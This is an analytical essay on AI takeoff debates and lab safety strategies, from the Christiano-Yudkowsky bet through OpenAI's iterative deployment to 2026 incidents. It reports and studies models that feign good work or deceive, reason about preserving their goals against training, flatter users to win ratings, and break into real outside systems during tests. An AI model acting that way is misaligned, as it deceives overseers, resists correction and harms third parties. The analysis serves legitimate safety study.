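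In two of his own forecasts, Christiano underestimated how much money AI would bring in. He guessed that OpenAI's programming model Codex would soon earn less than $10 million a year, and that this would then double annually. Even starting from $10 million in 2022, that would reach only $160 million in 2026, and AI coding tools have earned far more. He also expected Nvidia to fall behind other companies exposed to AI as competitors eroded its large markup on chips, but it became the most valuable company in the world. Neither mistake is much evidence of a jump in ability, since coding tools improved through a long series of models.

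Christiano and Yudkowsky wanted to bet on a question where their predictions differed, but had trouble finding one. Yudkowsky's theory allowed ordinary progress until the end of the world, so they often made the same predictions for the next few years. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano put the chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level by 2025 at under 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at over 16%. Christiano had initially said under 4%, but raised his estimate after looking at past problems and the scores needed for a medal. He kept his estimate at 4% for an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those years.

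They measured the winner's credit in bits, using the ratio of the probabilities that each had given to the actual outcome:

an AI wins gold: log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

no AI wins gold: log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

One bit of evidence would double Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's for someone who had trusted them equally. Christiano later added that it would be reasonable to update much less, because neither of them had thought carefully about the question. But he said losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

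Yudkowsky won the bet after Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-level results in July 2025. Axios reported in *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) that the organizers certified Google's result, while OpenAI tested its model on the problems without entering. According to a comment under the original bet, a prediction market on the question resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

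The result was a smaller leap than the odds suggest. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that both models solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. These five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved before. Christiano had said that he would update less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems. Google DeepMind had also reached silver-medal standard a year earlier, so there was an intermediate step. AI has since solved far harder math problems, which is further evidence that Christiano expected too little of it.

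He had warned that the bet would provide little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people were then working on theorem proving. The outcome mainly counts against his estimate of how soon AI would be good at mathematics, which could be badly wrong even if progress comes without jumps.

The debate moved readers toward Yudkowsky, according to Alexander. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability of a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition fell by about 4%, to 69%. In a small survey, the median answer rose from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (Christiano) to 9 (Yudkowsky).

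### The first attempt that has to succeed

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a June 2022 list of some forty reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky argued that people have to align AI correctly on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system capable of killing everybody, because they will not survive to correct a mistake. He thought human scientists could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries. Retries matter because even if each attempt had only an independent 10% chance of success, 22 attempts would have about a 90% chance of at least one success.

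His example of what retries make possible was a simple change inside neural networks. Early networks passed signals through an S-shaped function, the sigmoid, whose slope is never more than 1/4. Training multiplies such slopes together from layer to layer, so over ten layers they can shrink the correction signal to

(1/4)^10 ≈ one millionth

of its original strength, if the weights do not make up for it. A function called the ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, has a slope of 1 wherever it is active. It is simpler and works better, but researchers took decades to find it and adopt it widely. Yudkowsky expected people to face the first critical try with the alignment equivalent of sigmoids.

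He thought testing weaker systems first would not solve this. Developers have to train an AI in conditions where its mistakes are survivable, then use it in very different conditions where they are not. Some problems may not appear until the AI is powerful enough to be dangerous. Developers also could not just stay with weak systems, because somebody else would eventually build a dangerous one. He thought stopping everyone else would require an AI that was itself powerful enough to be dangerous.

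In a reply the same month, Christiano agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but disagreed that they could learn little before then. He argued that researchers can create small examples of alignment failures, study them and test remedies, as in other sciences. But nothing forces a company to solve a problem that has not yet hurt anyone, and experiments do not show which small example most resembles the eventual danger. He therefore thought the lack of retries made the problem much harder for institutions and less so for science.

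The labs' experiments can be useful even if they do not guarantee that the last step will work. But a company that treats a good record on weaker systems as proof that the next one is safe claims more than Christiano did. He also expected that AI could go from doing a tiny share of intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years, which would limit the number of rounds of learning.

In August 2022 eight members of DeepMind's alignment team published their opinions of Yudkowsky's arguments, without attaching names to individual answers. They mostly agreed that an AI's capabilities would extend beyond the tasks its developers had in mind, and that some problems would arise only in dangerous settings. They mostly rejected the claim that safety required a single decisive act by a small group. They were divided on whether many alignment problems stay hidden below some level of intelligence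 and whether rapid gains would break several safety measures at once, both of which are central to whether alignment methods carry over to more capable AI. They also listed smooth capability growth as a point of disagreement. They were speaking for themselves, not for DeepMind, but their answers show that alignment researchers at the lab disagreed about two parts of the continuity premise.

### The sharp left turn

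Soares's essay of July 2022 gives a more specific account of how carry-over could fail, which he called the "sharp left turn". He expected that some AI would eventually generalize well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without explicit training in each. Humans similarly reached the Moon with brains that evolution had never selected for building rockets. He expected the AI's good behavior to break down at the same time, because it had always been superficial.

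The argument depends on a difference between capabilities and goals. An engineer with a false belief about steel finds out when the bridge falls down. Failures expose mistakes like this in every field, and methods of reasoning that work in one field often work in others, so many different kinds of training can lead to the same general abilities. But no such failure corrects an AI that competently pursues the wrong goal. Training can only reward behavior, and very different goals can produce the same behavior on the training tasks.

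Soares's main example was evolution. Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, but it did not make people want descendants above all else, and they invented contraception once they understood enough biology.

Soares had a fairly sudden change in mind, but goals can also fail to generalize while capability rises smoothly. Suppose developers train a model on tasks where doing good work and merely appearing to do good work always earn the same reward. Training then gives no evidence about which of the two the model is pursuing. In these invented figures, each new model takes on more work that people cannot easily check:

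| Model | Tasks completed to people's apparent satisfaction | Tasks where good work and the appearance of it differ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 1% |
| Second | 85% | 5% |
| Third | 90% | 15% |
| Fourth | 95% | 30% |

If the models are pursuing the appearance of good work, the share of tasks on which they may deceive people rises from 1% to 30% without a jump at any stage, while measured performance steadily improves. Gradual progress gives the developers a chance to catch the problem in the first or second model, but they have to find the right cases and fix the goal, not just teach the model to avoid getting caught.

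Christiano thought natural selection was a weak analogy for training because nobody steers selection, and he preferred the analogy of animal breeding. He thought that if people had deliberately bred humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, humans would quite likely have those traits. He expected such breeding to keep working well beyond present human abilities if the smartest friendly people ran it carefully, though it might eventually break down. His analogy assumes that breeders can tell a friendly animal from one that only acts friendly, which is easier with dogs than with an AI that understands the test.

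Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, made a more detailed case against the evolutionary argument in 2023. He argued in part that culture had given humans a one-time gain with no equivalent in AI, and he estimated its size. He assumed that a brain makes about two small learning updates a second, or roughly 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. If culture preserves one ten-thousandth of this learning, it still accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times faster than evolution.

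Pope also denied that contraception shows a trained system changing its behavior in a new environment. He argued that ancient and modern people each learned their values during their own lifetimes, in different surroundings. In machine-learning terms they are separate training runs, so it is unsurprising that their values differ.

He then asked whether safety methods keep working as AI improves, listing eight alignment techniques, including RLHF, and eleven recent technical advances. He did not expect any of the 88 pairings of a technique with an advance to conflict catastrophically. For example, RLHF should still work after developers switch to training a smaller model on more data, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla. His main exception was methods that depend on a network's internal structure, because researchers might have to rebuild those methods for a new design. He urged people to measure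 such conflicts.

Pope did not rule out a fast takeoff. He thought AI might greatly speed up AI research, or improve itself by choosing its own training data. He considered letting AI choose its data riskier, because models get their values largely from their data. One reader objected that his account did not explain a second jump, which came when enough modern humans began living and working together.

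His argument considerably weakens evolution as evidence for a sharp left turn. It is a weaker reply to Soares's claim that training cannot distinguish between goals that produce the same behavior, because that claim does not depend on human evolution. Most of the eleven advances made training cheaper or more stable. They do not test what happens when a model becomes much better at understanding its own situation, the change that worried MIRI.

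### Evidence from later models

Some later findings fit Pope's expectations. Developers have kept using RLHF and related methods through several generations of much stronger models, and cheating in Gray Swan's tests has not risen consistently with model capability.

Other cases look like a mild form of what Soares described. In the models that METR caught cheating in 2025, the ability to understand people's intentions had generalized to new tasks better than the tendency to act on them. But as far as anyone could tell, the models were not pursuing a hidden long-term goal, and the evaluators were able to find the cheating.

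The closest evidence on how a model might protect its goals comes from Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests models for deception. In October 2026 it reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would affect future models. The model seemed to be trying to preserve goals that it believed its developers wanted, and Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

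MIRI researchers had predicted this kind of reasoning in 2016, when they argued that a learner able to foresee changes to its goals would have a reason to prevent them. Apollo's report makes that prediction more credible for systems built with known methods. It also counts against assuming that a model's behavior in training shows how it will behave afterwards. The report is not evidence of a sharp left turn, because the reasoning was occasional, the goals appeared to be ones the developers would endorse, and capability did not leap at the same time.

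The report also gives some support to Christiano, because researchers found the behavior in a system that could not yet take over the world, and they can now study it. They could detect it because the model wrote down its reasoning. If a later model reasoned the same way without writing it out, its developers would need another way to detect the behavior.

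## Deployment as a way to learn safety, from the GPT-3 API to ChatGPT, 2020 to 2022

In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that researchers can study alignment failures in systems too weak to be dangerous. By then, OpenAI had spent two years on a more ambitious version of this idea. It released systems to customers, watched what went wrong, and treated the lessons as preparation for stronger systems.

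### A model that OpenAI could take back

One of OpenAI's worries about GPT-2 in 2019 was that nobody can recall a published model, so the company kept GPT-3 on its own computers. On June 11, 2020, it opened an API (application programming interface), which lets customers' programs send text to the model and receive its continuation. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model: sales would help pay for its research, few small businesses could afford to run so large a model themselves, and OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily. It admitted that it could not predict how people would use its models, and wrote that it "feels inherently safer" to start with limited access and broaden it over time.

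OpenAI first released the GPT-3 API in a private beta and reviewed each application before it could go live. Reviewers asked who the end users would be and how open-ended the application was. A program that lets anyone generate unlimited text from any prompt is easier to misuse than one in which a person checks the output. OpenAI promised to cut off customers who used the API for harassment, spam or deception, though this would not undo harm they had already caused. It also promised to revise the list of permitted uses as it gained experience.

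OpenAI also expected that seeing which problems arose in real use would help it deploy future AI safely, but it did not argue that future systems would have the same problems.

### InstructGPT

GPT-3 had learned to continue text, which is different from doing what a user asks. When asked in French to write a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced more writing assignments, as if the request were one item on a list. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 OpenAI trained to follow instructions, wrote the story.

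Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three training steps, for which OpenAI hired about 40 contractors:

1. Demonstrations: the contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. Comparisons: for 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers. A reward model learned to predict their preferences.
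3. Reinforcement learning: the model answered 31,000 prompts, and training made answers with a high predicted reward more likely.

Ranking saves the contractors time because putting *K* answers in order gives *K*(*K* − 1)/2 comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. The reward model turns scores into probabilities with the same formula that OpenAI and DeepMind used for simulated robots in 2017.

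To keep the model from exploiting errors in the reward model, the researchers subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model that had learned from demonstrations:

reward − *β* · ln(*p*_new / *p*_old)

Here *p*_new is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, *p*_old is the probability that the demonstration-trained model assigns to it, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. If *β* were 0.1, for example, an answer that had become 20 times as likely would lose 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3 points.

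The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training the largest InstructGPT model took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of what GPT-3 had needed.

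In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the company called this the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. Customers had written many of the training prompts while trying an earlier InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had put on the API a year before.

These prompts differed considerably from academic tests. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on each of two large collections of academic tasks, and the contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. The comparison favored InstructGPT somewhat, because the test prompts came from the same source as its training prompts, but it is still good evidence that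 OpenAI learned something from its customers that existing tests had missed.

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when users asked it to be respectful, but much more toxic when they asked it to be toxic. OpenAI acknowledged that training a model to follow instructions may make it easier to misuse, and that teaching it to refuse reliably was an open problem.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* called the feedback loop between research and use essential to refining its methods. It acknowledged the disadvantage of not directly facing problems that occur only in superhuman systems, but argued that RLHF would still matter for such systems because proposals such as debate and recursive reward modeling build on it.

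### Misuse that OpenAI had not expected

In OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), Miles Brundage and seven colleagues made the most direct case for learning from deployment. They wrote that they had learned far more about safety and misuse from deployment than they could have from research alone.

Their best evidence was that OpenAI had wrongly predicted how people would misuse its models. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation and, with its programming model Codex, for malicious software. It detected and stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3, but their purposes were much more varied. Some wrote spam for dubious medical products, and others used the model to act out racist fantasies.

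OpenAI limited the length of the model's output because past propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. It then let a small number of customers generate longer text and found that the limit, which inconvenienced customers, had little effect on violations of its rules. It came to suspect that short posts drawing attention to misleading content could be a greater danger than long articles.

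These examples support the claim that a company can discover unexpected misuse by releasing a model, but they give little idea of how much misuse it missed. OpenAI published no incident statistics in the post, though it said it was exploring ways to share some that year, and it asked what kinds of incidents it might be missing. Its rules and detection systems had originally looked for the misuse it expected, so a skilled group misusing the model in other ways could have gone unnoticed.

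In a footnote, the authors said they were not suggesting that every developer should adopt the same approach or that it would suit every possible AI system. They also noted that some models would benefit more than others from study before release.

### Opening DALL-E 2 by degrees

OpenAI followed this approach most closely with DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. In the spring of 2022, it gave access to a small group of artists, researchers and other trusted users. On May 18 it said it would admit up to 1,000 more people a week. On July 20 it said it would invite a million people within weeks and begin charging for extra images, and in September it removed the waiting list.

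Users had made more than three million images by May. According to Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, OpenAI's systems flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags. The confirmed rate was therefore below

0.0005 × 0.30 = 0.00015

or 150 images per million. The figure omits violations that nobody flagged, and early users were a selected group who knew that OpenAI was watching. By September, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), more than 1.5 million people were making over two million images a day. At the May rate, even these would include up to 300 confirmed violations daily.

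OpenAI changed DALL·E 2 in response to what it saw in early use. Users flagged biased images, and OpenAI says in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* that their reports helped it develop and evaluate a remedy. After the change, a request for a "CEO" that didn't specify race or gender, for example, produced a more varied set of people. *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) also lists more accurate content filters and a ban on uploading realistic faces. OpenAI clearly found and fixed faults before a wider release, but the model stayed much the same while the number of users grew, so these cases provide little evidence that the fixes would work on a more capable model.

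### The August 2022 plan

OpenAI stated the continuity premise most plainly in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), a plan by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. They wanted to use human feedback to align current systems, train AI to help people evaluate harder work, and eventually have AI do most alignment research. They thought they probably didn't need fundamentally new ideas about alignment to build systems that could substantially advance this research.

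The plan included the premise in a list of its limitations. It said that aligning AGI would probably involve very different problems from aligning the systems of 2022, but described the expected transition as "somewhat continuous". It added that if there were major jumps or changes of paradigm, most lessons from models like InstructGPT might not be directly useful. The plan thus made the usefulness of these lessons depend on AGI both arriving gradually and being built with the same methods. It gave no argument for expecting either, although Christiano had published a detailed case for gradual arrival while working at OpenAI.

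They also said they did not expect RLHF to be enough for AGI, because people would not be able to judge much of what a stronger model did, and the model might learn to tell people what they wanted to hear. They acknowledged that even the weakest model able to help with alignment research might be too dangerous if poorly aligned.

For the near term, the plan gave another example of what OpenAI had learned from deployment. Some customers found InstructGPT's writing much less creative than GPT-3's, a difference the researchers had not noticed when testing it on public benchmarks. OpenAI had also trained a model to criticize its own summaries, and its comments helped people find 50% more flaws on average.

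*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a critique, pointed out that an AI research assistant could also speed up work on dangerous capabilities. Leike had acknowledged this in March. Empirical alignment research involves much the same work as other machine-learning research, so a system that could automate alignment research might already be automating the rest.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free "research preview". It had trained the chatbot with nearly the same methods it had used for InstructGPT, starting from a model that had finished training early that year. In the announcement, OpenAI (2022) called the release the "latest step in OpenAI's iterative deployment of increasingly safe and useful AI systems".

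OpenAI wrote that lessons from GPT-3 and Codex had shaped the safeguards, and that RLHF had substantially reduced harmful and untruthful answers. It hoped for "user feedback on issues that we are not already aware of", and offered prizes of up to $500 in API credit for useful reports. It was particularly interested in harm that might arise without anyone trying to provoke it. OpenAI looked forward to carrying "the lessons from this release into the deployment of more capable systems".

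According to the announcement, ChatGPT also sometimes gave plausible but false answers, a fault OpenAI did not yet know how to fix. Training it to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly, and the reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check against.

ChatGPT was only slightly more capable than models OpenAI already offered, but it reached far more users. According to a press account quoted by Willison (2023), employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and a million people had used it within five days. Many employees who were not directly involved, including some who worked on safety, had not realized that it had launched. In March OpenAI had recommended starting with a small user base, but it did not do so with ChatGPT.

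### The loop and its conditions

The argument running through these documents is a loop. A company releases a system, observes how it fails, fixes what it can, and then releases a stronger one. OpenAI restated the argument in March 2025, when it wrote that deployment helps safety. For the loop to make the next system safe, five conditions have to hold:

| Condition | Why the loop needs it | What OpenAI had written by the end of 2022 |
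|---|---|---|
| Small steps | Each system has to resemble one that people have already studied | Defended starting with few users, and expected a "somewhat continuous" path to AGI without arguing for it |
| Visible failures | The company cannot fix what nobody notices | Gave examples of faults it had found through deployment, and admitted that it might be missing others |
| Recoverable harm | Some harm happens before anyone can learn from it | Argued that it could restrict or end access to an API, which does not cover harm that nobody can undo |
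| Fixes that carry over | A remedy has to work on the next system too | Reported that RLHF had helped with several models, but expected it not to be enough for AGI |
| Time to adapt | The company and society have to respond before the next release | Repeated the Charter's worry about a race, without arguing that there would be enough time |

OpenAI best defended its claim that failures would be visible, because it had concrete cases. Its argument that harm would be recoverable was sound for misuse by customers, but not for a model that acts against its operators. It mostly assumed that each new system would be a small enough step from the last and that there would be time between steps.

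Learning from deployment requires harm to be recoverable, because the company discovers a failure only after it has happened. If each conversation has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a failure, the company needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and in that many conversations it will happen about three times on average. Three insulting replies do little harm compared with the benefit of finding the fault. But the method is useless for a failure whose first occurrence is a catastrophe, which was Yudkowsky's point about the first critical try.

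### Rivals, revenue and hidden failures

A successful release can shorten the time available for the next round of the loop, and having that time was part of what made release seem safe. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* describes how ChatGPT set off a frenzy of investment, and other companies hurried to compete. But ChatGPT also made regulators pay attention to risks that few of them had considered. Altman defends early releases more broadly in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), writing that they let people form intuitions about AI and let society and the technology change together. He concedes that the strategy was "quite controversial at the time", but counts it among OpenAI's best decisions and says it has become the industry standard. He does not weigh the regulators' attention against the race, though ChatGPT led to both.

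Critics can also point to OpenAI's commercial motive. The company listed revenue first among its reasons for the API, and three months later it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft. OpenAI replied that it needed money to pursue its mission and that safety and usefulness often go together. InstructGPT began as research on long-term alignment, and customers overwhelmingly preferred it. But Brundage and his colleagues accepted that safety and usefulness would not always go together. More powerful systems often take longer to evaluate, which delays profits, and a tool for fully automated copywriting may suit its users while filling the internet with poor text. The commercial motive does not refute the argument for deployment, but it gives a company a reason to decide too readily that a release meets the conditions, and in these years OpenAI made that decision itself.

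For later systems, the most serious objection is that users cannot see some failures. A customer notices when a model ignores an instruction, but may not notice a subtle error in a long program. A model that behaves well because it detects that people are watching would also have a good record in deployment. OpenAI's answer in August 2022 was to give evaluators AI assistance, such as the model that criticized summaries. This makes more faults visible, but OpenAI warned that it could also amplify subtle biases or weaknesses in the assistant. Developing such assistance is also a separate research program that product releases do little to advance.

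### Why DeepMind and Anthropic waited

DeepMind shared some of these expectations about language models. In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues said that a central reason for building Gopher was to help develop safe AI, and noted that amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling all need capable language models. They also thought developers could correct many harms faster after pretraining, because companies rarely retrain such expensive models from scratch. Their recommendations included monitoring and staged release.

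Yet DeepMind did not release Gopher. It dated the model to December 2020, described it publicly a year later, and stated that only its own researchers would use it. According to the paper, most of the necessary safety work still had to be done. DeepMind could thus agree with OpenAI about learning from real systems while restricting whose use it learned from.

DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow shows how a company can run much of the feedback loop without a public release. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes how paid raters tried to make Sparrow break a specified rule, such as the rule against giving medical advice. DeepMind trained one reward model on the raters' preferences and another to predict rule violations. When Sparrow was trained only on preferences, people liked its answers more, but it broke more rules. Adding the rule model and conversations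 with hostile users to the training reduced the violations, and people still preferred Sparrow to the starting model.

This method works best for problems that somebody has already thought of. Sparrow improved on most of the rules tested, but not on insults, stereotypes, or medical and legal advice. One likely reason is that DeepMind collected less data on these rules to protect the raters' well-being. Public users might have been needed to reveal a problem like OpenAI's medical spammers, because paid raters testing an assigned rule aren't trying to sell a product.

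Hassabis told TIME, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things". Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, dates the remark to November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release. Hassabis also complained that some developers were like experimenters who didn't realize they were holding dangerous material. DeepMind was considering a private beta of Sparrow in 2023, after more work on features such as citing sources. In March 2023, Hassabis said that developers should use the scientific method to understand systems before releasing them (Axios, *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky*, 2023).

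DeepMind was less cautious about publishing methods than about releasing products. Its internal ethics board discussed whether publishing the Chinchilla results would help careless companies build stronger models. DeepMind published them anyway, partly because other people already knew about the effect. Withholding a product therefore did not prevent DeepMind from speeding up its rivals.

Anthropic went further and withheld a chatbot it had already trained, an early version of Claude. It finished training the model in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees, and Dario Amodei decided to keep testing it internally. According to NDTV, he later said on a podcast that the company feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely.

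OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after Anthropic's decision, and the race began anyway. Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that he suspected the decision was right, though it was "not totally clear-cut". The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and it could delay a race only until another company released something similar, but Anthropic could not have known how soon that would happen.

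Anthropic also saw value in learning from use. Amodei regarded the dangers of AI as an empirical question that requires building and studying powerful systems. Before offering Claude more widely in March 2023, the company spent several months testing it "in the wild" with partners such as Notion and DuckDuckGo (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude*, 2023). The companies therefore differed less about learning from real systems than about when outsiders should take part. Belief in gradual progress does not settle that question, because a company that expects many intermediate systems can either release each one to learn from it or hold some back so that the next ones arrive more slowly.

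### The loop in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users complained that the new version flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Two of the loop's conditions held, since the failure was visible and OpenAI could reverse the release.

But user feedback had also contributed to the problem. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. User feedback is useful evidence about a model's faults, but once a company trains on it, it also becomes a reward that the model can learn to exploit. The flattery was crude enough that people complained, but a subtler version might have earned good ratings without being noticed.

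Companies released some of the strongest models of 2026 more cautiously. In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, giving it only to selected organizations so that they could secure their own software. In June, it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This staged release was closer to GPT-3's private beta than to the launch of ChatGPT. It also suits a danger whose consequences are hard to reverse, since Anthropic could not sensibly wait to learn from criminals which attacks worked. The restricted release gave early users time to adapt by repairing their systems.

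OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the request of the US government, whose concerns included national security. In 2020, the company alone had decided how quickly to widen access to GPT-3.

Other incidents in 2026 happened before release, so restricting release could not have prevented them. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems during tests.

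Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, so the failures were visible enough to study. But the loop rests on the assumption that outsiders become exposed to a system when it is released, and here the testing itself exposed them. The cautious approach has this problem too, because holding a capable agent back for internal study protects other people only if the test environment contains it. A company therefore needs a way to limit and reverse harm before it runs the first test.

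## Labs defend the premise in writing and propose to keep progress gradual, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan described the path to AGI as "somewhat continuous" but gave no argument for that claim. Over the next three years, all three labs published longer statements of their expectations, and Google DeepMind defended its own in detail. By late 2026, Dario Amodei and others at the labs were asking governments to help keep progress gradual.

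### OpenAI's preference for a gradual transition

In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), Altman wrote that a gradual transition to a world with AGI "is better than a sudden one" because it would give people time to understand the technology and governments time to regulate it while the stakes were fairly low. He therefore favored iterative deployment, which he hoped would also give people more than one chance to get things right.

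Altman presented this as a preference, not a forecast. He wrote that takeoff could be slow or fast. If AI became able to speed up its own development, he expected the final stages to go quickly even after a slow start. He also thought OpenAI would need new alignment techniques as its models became more powerful, so he did not promise that existing ones would carry over.

He did argue that developers could influence the speed of takeoff. He and many of his colleagues thought it would be safest for AGI to come soon and then improve slowly, and that an early start made a slow takeoff more likely because there would be less hardware overhang. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips grows fourfold every year. If developers learn how to build AGI now and need every chip they can get, they cannot make it much larger until someone manufactures more. If they learn how four years later, they have 4⁴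 = 256 times as many chips and can immediately train a far larger system or run hundreds of copies.

The weakness of this argument is that companies buy chips because AI looks profitable, and ChatGPT had just persuaded many of them that it was. If, for example, an early start raised the growth of the chip stock from fourfold to sixfold a year, takeoff would begin with fewer chips, but after four years the stock would be 1,296 times its starting size instead of 256 times. Altman did not estimate which effect would be stronger, and the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies now spend each year suggest that the effect on investment is large. He also proposed that leading developers might at some point limit the growth of computing power used to train new models, but if factories kept making chips during such a limit, they could create the overhang he wanted to avoid.

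In March 2025 OpenAI described AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published that November, was less definite and set out two schools of thought. In one, AI is a "normal technology" that society has time to adapt to. In the other, superintelligence develops and spreads faster than anything people have seen, and ordinary regulation can do little about it. OpenAI did not choose between them. It hoped safety research would help the world decide whether to slow down as AI approached recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI). It also expected AI to make only "very small discoveries" in 2026, but AI's results in mathematics that year were much larger.

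### Anthropic's plans for three scenarios

*Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, gave more reasons to expect rapid progress than to expect gradual progress. Besides citing the scaling laws, Anthropic noted that in 2019 it had seemed possible that AI would stall on logical reasoning, long-term memory or combining text with images. By 2023 developers had got past some of these obstacles, including logical reasoning. Training a leading model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so spending could still grow.

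This supports the view that known methods would keep working. But Anthropic also wrote that large models can change in sudden and unpredictable ways. It added that using AI in AI research could make the transition "especially swift", and said it might have preferred a transition that took centuries.

Anthropic treated carry-over as an open question. It did not want to "blithely assume" that the solutions to current problems would also solve later ones, so it planned for three levels of difficulty:

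| How hard safety turns out to be | What would be true | What Anthropic planned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Existing methods such as RLHF are largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses and help policymakers with misuse and disruption |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but enough focused work can prevent it | Find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread them |
| Nearly or completely impossible | People cannot control an AI much more capable than they are | Collect evidence of this and "sound the alarm" |

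The trouble, as Anthropic acknowledged, is that the worst case might look like the easy one until very powerful systems exist. Suppose a company puts the chance of the worst case at 20%. A safety test on current models gives a good result 90% of the time in the worst case and 95% of the time otherwise. After a good result, the chance of the worst case is still

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 19%

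Anthropic responded by acting as though the worst case might be true until it had sufficient evidence against it. It also set up research on how far a safety technique's success can be extrapolated to more capable models.

*Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, a critical note on Andy Matuschak's website, objects that Anthropic did not discuss incentives. The company's founders, investors and employees would all have strong reasons to speed up, and Anthropic did not explain why they would resist or why other labs would adopt its safety work. The objection is especially serious for the worst case, in which Anthropic would have to argue against its own business.

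### Google DeepMind's assumption that current methods will continue

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, gave the most complete defense of the premise by any of the three labs. They wrote that developers must prepare for harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, rather than learn from it afterward. Since nobody can prepare for everything, they chose to work on dangers they could foresee and leave others for later, including superintelligence and AI that edits its own weights. That choice is reasonable only if they will recognize the postponed dangers before they arise.

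They therefore listed their assumptions about how AI would develop. Two of these, that current methods will continue and that capability will not make large jumps, match the first two parts of the continuity premise. The others are that AI will not stop improving at human level, that nobody knows when AGI will arrive (though 2030 is plausible), and that progress may accelerate.

Shah and colleagues defined current methods as learning and search with large amounts of data and computing power, along with algorithms that use both more efficiently. The definition covers language models and the agents people build from them. The assumption would be false if progress stalled or the field switched to a different method.

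Against a wall, they argued that the inputs to AI could keep growing. The computing power used in the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. The number of mobile phones only doubled each year at its fastest. Better algorithms had also halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which is equivalent to having 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, times as much computing power each year. Together, these gave

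4 × 2.8 ≈ 11 times as much effective computing power a year

Sevilla and colleagues (2024) examined whether developers could train a model in 2030 with 10,000 times the computing power used to train GPT-4. They considered electricity, chips, training data and the time a signal takes to pass through a network, and thought none of these would prevent it. Shah and colleagues relied mainly on the past record for the separate claim that more inputs would produce more capability. They considered the support for this claim reasonable but not certain.

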